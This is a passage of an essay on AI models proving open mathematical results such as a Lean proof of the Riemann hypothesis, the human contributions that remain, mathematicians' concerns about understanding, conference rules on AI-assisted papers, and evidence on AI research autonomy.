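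There is good evidence that the models apply known tricks in new places. The mathematician Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer still calls the solutions deeply creative, and notes that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. Much of what people mean by insight is seeing that a trick fits where nobody had thought to use it.

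A critic could still define an insight problem as one that no computer procedure can solve. That would make the failed prediction true by definition, like the version of the reward hypothesis in which intelligence means maximising reward.

The same results count against Kumar and colleagues' expectation that disorder inside networks would do most harm at the frontiers of knowledge. The model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, and its network may still be disordered, but it produced hundreds of new results there.

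### What people still supplied

Roitblat's list of human contributions includes choosing problems, and the critique is much stronger on this point. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Alpöge chose to work on it. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems for its October release from those that mathematicians had left open. Alpöge praises the "good taste" of people at OpenAI in picking certain earlier problems, one of which led him to expect that a much harder problem would soon be solved.

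People also had to make the problems precise. Erdős stated some of his ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website collecting Erdős's problems, worked out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Others choose problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. The research group Epoch AI, for example, has collected unsolved problems for which a specially written program can recognise a correct solution.

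People also set the test of a proof. Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed it into Lean without the words "greater than 2", a model could refute it with the number 2, and Lean would accept the refutation. Experts therefore still have to check the formal statement, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

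They have done so for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why the five theorems in the Lean files mean what they should. He also reports that Lean's proof checker accepted all 175,187 files, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors in the parts the theorems depend on.

Mathematical research of this kind therefore has one part of a well-structured problem, a definite test of success, but lacks the others. Nobody gave Claude a list of useful states between the primes and the proof, and the permitted steps in Lean are so general that they hardly narrow the search. Chess programs had the same sort of test, but people had also worked out that the programs should search a tree of moves.

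The mathematician Timothy Gowers and his group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he writes that language models can now prove such theorems without any insights of that kind. This is some direct evidence that people had to supply little of the method. If designers had put most of the intelligence into these systems, as the credit claim holds, one would expect to find it in such insights.

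OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. A prompt could suggest how to approach a problem, which would matter a good deal. But the problems were open, so the people who wrote the prompts did not already have the proofs.

Human mathematicians also work mostly on problems that someone else posed, and a person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would not get less credit because Riemann thought of it. So solving a problem takes no less intelligence when someone else supplied it. The explanatory claim still holds, however, because a proof does not explain why anyone wanted to prove the result.

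### Solving as a proxy for understanding

The results raised the question of what mathematicians had wanted from solving problems. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. They write that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

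The medallists' reasoning resembles the story of chess. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of progress in understanding, because whoever solved it had to find new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If a model produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without people understanding more. They also fear for students, who learn to form new questions by struggling with existing problems.

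The Riemann proof is an example. It appeared as about 17 million lines of code, without a conventional paper. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has written a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. The proof is correct, but judging by the guide, people do not yet understand it. Even Alpöge says he announced it before mastering the mathematics around it.

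Gowers did not sign the declaration. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including him, seek understanding largely to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. If he is right, mathematics has never had a single objective, and the companies chose one that many mathematicians share.

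In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof, as it sometimes does with human ones. This is a good answer for a single long proof but a weaker one for 372 results released on one day, because the number of mathematicians has not grown to match.

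A group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further than the medallists, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocks this in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of new identities. The complaint also seems odd because mathematicians had published the problems as open, and Erdős had offered $500 for settling the one about unit distances. But people who ask for a proof may also want understanding. When only people could solve such problems, a solution nearly always brought some, so nobody needed to ask for it separately. In May, in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026), Tao had urged mathematicians to be more explicit about their broader goals.

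### Asking authors to explain

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to build some of those goals into their rules. They write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors would struggle to explain why they study it or what the natural next steps are.

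The 2027 conference therefore limits each author to five papers. The papers are public and carry the names of their authors, who must all be human. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, why it matters, and the main ideas of the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk, but a person must give it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The organisers expected up to 1,600 this time, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

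The STOC rules require much of what a correct proof leaves out, but they test whether a person understands the work, not whether the model that helped produce it does. A model might explain well why a problem matters, but STOC has no reason to test this. The talk is also only a proxy for the author's understanding, since an author can rehearse a good explanation written by a model, and a thoughtful mathematician can be a bad speaker.

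### When the machine proposes the question

There is much less evidence about AI that chooses its own research questions. An early example is AM, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1976. It began with about a hundred elementary concepts and used some 250 rules to invent new ones and rate how interesting they were. It arrived at prime numbers by looking for numbers with very few divisors, and conjectured that every number can be broken into primes in only one way. Both were new to the program, though mathematicians had long known them. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's success to its programming language, Lisp, in which a small change to a short piece of code often produced another sensible mathematical idea. This was an example of the anthropogenic debt that Roitblat later described.

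Today's models constantly propose questions while solving a larger problem. Claude's suggestion about √X was a conjecture about what would work. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on 1,484,729 separate declarations, including definitions and intermediate theorems. Many come from existing libraries or from Lean itself, but a proof that long also needs many statements that no person had written down. Like the quarry in the pebble collector example, these new statements serve a goal that came from outside. Mathematicians have yet to find out whether any of them deserves attention for its own sake.

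The most valuable part of a piece of mathematics can be the preparation. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminary definitions are right, and the preliminaries as easier still. The achievement was thinking of those preliminaries, which a test that consists of proving a given statement cannot reward directly.

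A good question can also come from failure. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. The first five cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between neighbours are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that repeated differences eventually become constant for any power, and that for nth powers the constant is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He had made no real progress on Fermat's theorem, but he had spent happy hours finding something else worth knowing. If he had been rewarded only for proving the theorem, he would have received no reward for this work.

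METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had models design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. This is the most direct evidence that current models are poor at choosing what to study, at least in this field. It would be stronger with a comparison to people, since experienced researchers probably reject most of what newcomers propose too. The judges' own ideas about which evaluations the field needs may also have influenced their verdicts, whereas the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on the judges' taste.

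### Work with and without a clear test

The evaluation task was part of a wider study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. The newest tasks are harder, but their answers can still be marked right or wrong.

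| Task | What decides success | Result in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Lean accepts every step | Riemann hypothesis proved |
| METR's harder tasks with checkable answers | A definite right answer | Horizon of up to 27 hours |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Judgment | Worse than people |
| Designing a useful AI evaluation | METR researchers' opinion | None judged useful |

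This pattern arises because reward training suits work that a program can check, and is hard to apply when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Mowshowitz quotes the reaction to the Riemann proof of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who predicted that its methods would make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, because one can also test whether an AI system is better at building AI. His prediction is consistent with Roitblat's view that a definite criterion is important, but the two disagree about how far a system with one can go.

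AI systems' success at research tasks depends on more than having a clear test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives figures for the company's own research. In October, its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff had given them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Serving code is fairly easy to test, since it has to run quickly and return the right output. Deciding whether a training run looks healthy seems to need more judgment, yet the agents succeeded at monitoring runs about three times as often.

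The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret precisely, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate would go up without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to assign only suitable tasks. If researchers instead started assigning harder tasks, the rise would understate the improvement.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That figure covers contributions as different as correcting a variable name and deciding what the program is for, and only the second supplies a goal.

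Whether the gap between the two kinds of work is closing depends on how one measures it. METR found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. But philosophical judgment has no time horizon to compare with the one for software, which is growing very quickly, so these figures don't show that the harder-to-score work is catching up. Systems that write their own checks, such as the one Feng and colleagues built for office tasks, might help by turning vague requests into testable ones. Success in mathematics might also help. The AI industry has invested heavily in the belief that proving theorems leads to more general reasoning, as Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes.

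Even if the gap closed, we would not know where goals come from. METR asked for evaluations, OpenAI's researchers handed over tasks, and DeepMind's engineers had products to build, so people supplied the goal each time. A model that designed excellent evaluations on request would have shown good judgment about what is worth measuring, which Roitblat rightly counts as part of intelligence, but we still would not know whether it would have taken up the subject unasked. To investigate that, researchers could give several copies of a model the same library and computing budget for a year, with no assignment. Mathematicians could then compare the copies' questions with those of human researchers, without knowing which were which. Those running the experiment would also need to check whether each copy kept pursuing its questions when an easier route to a publishable result appeared.
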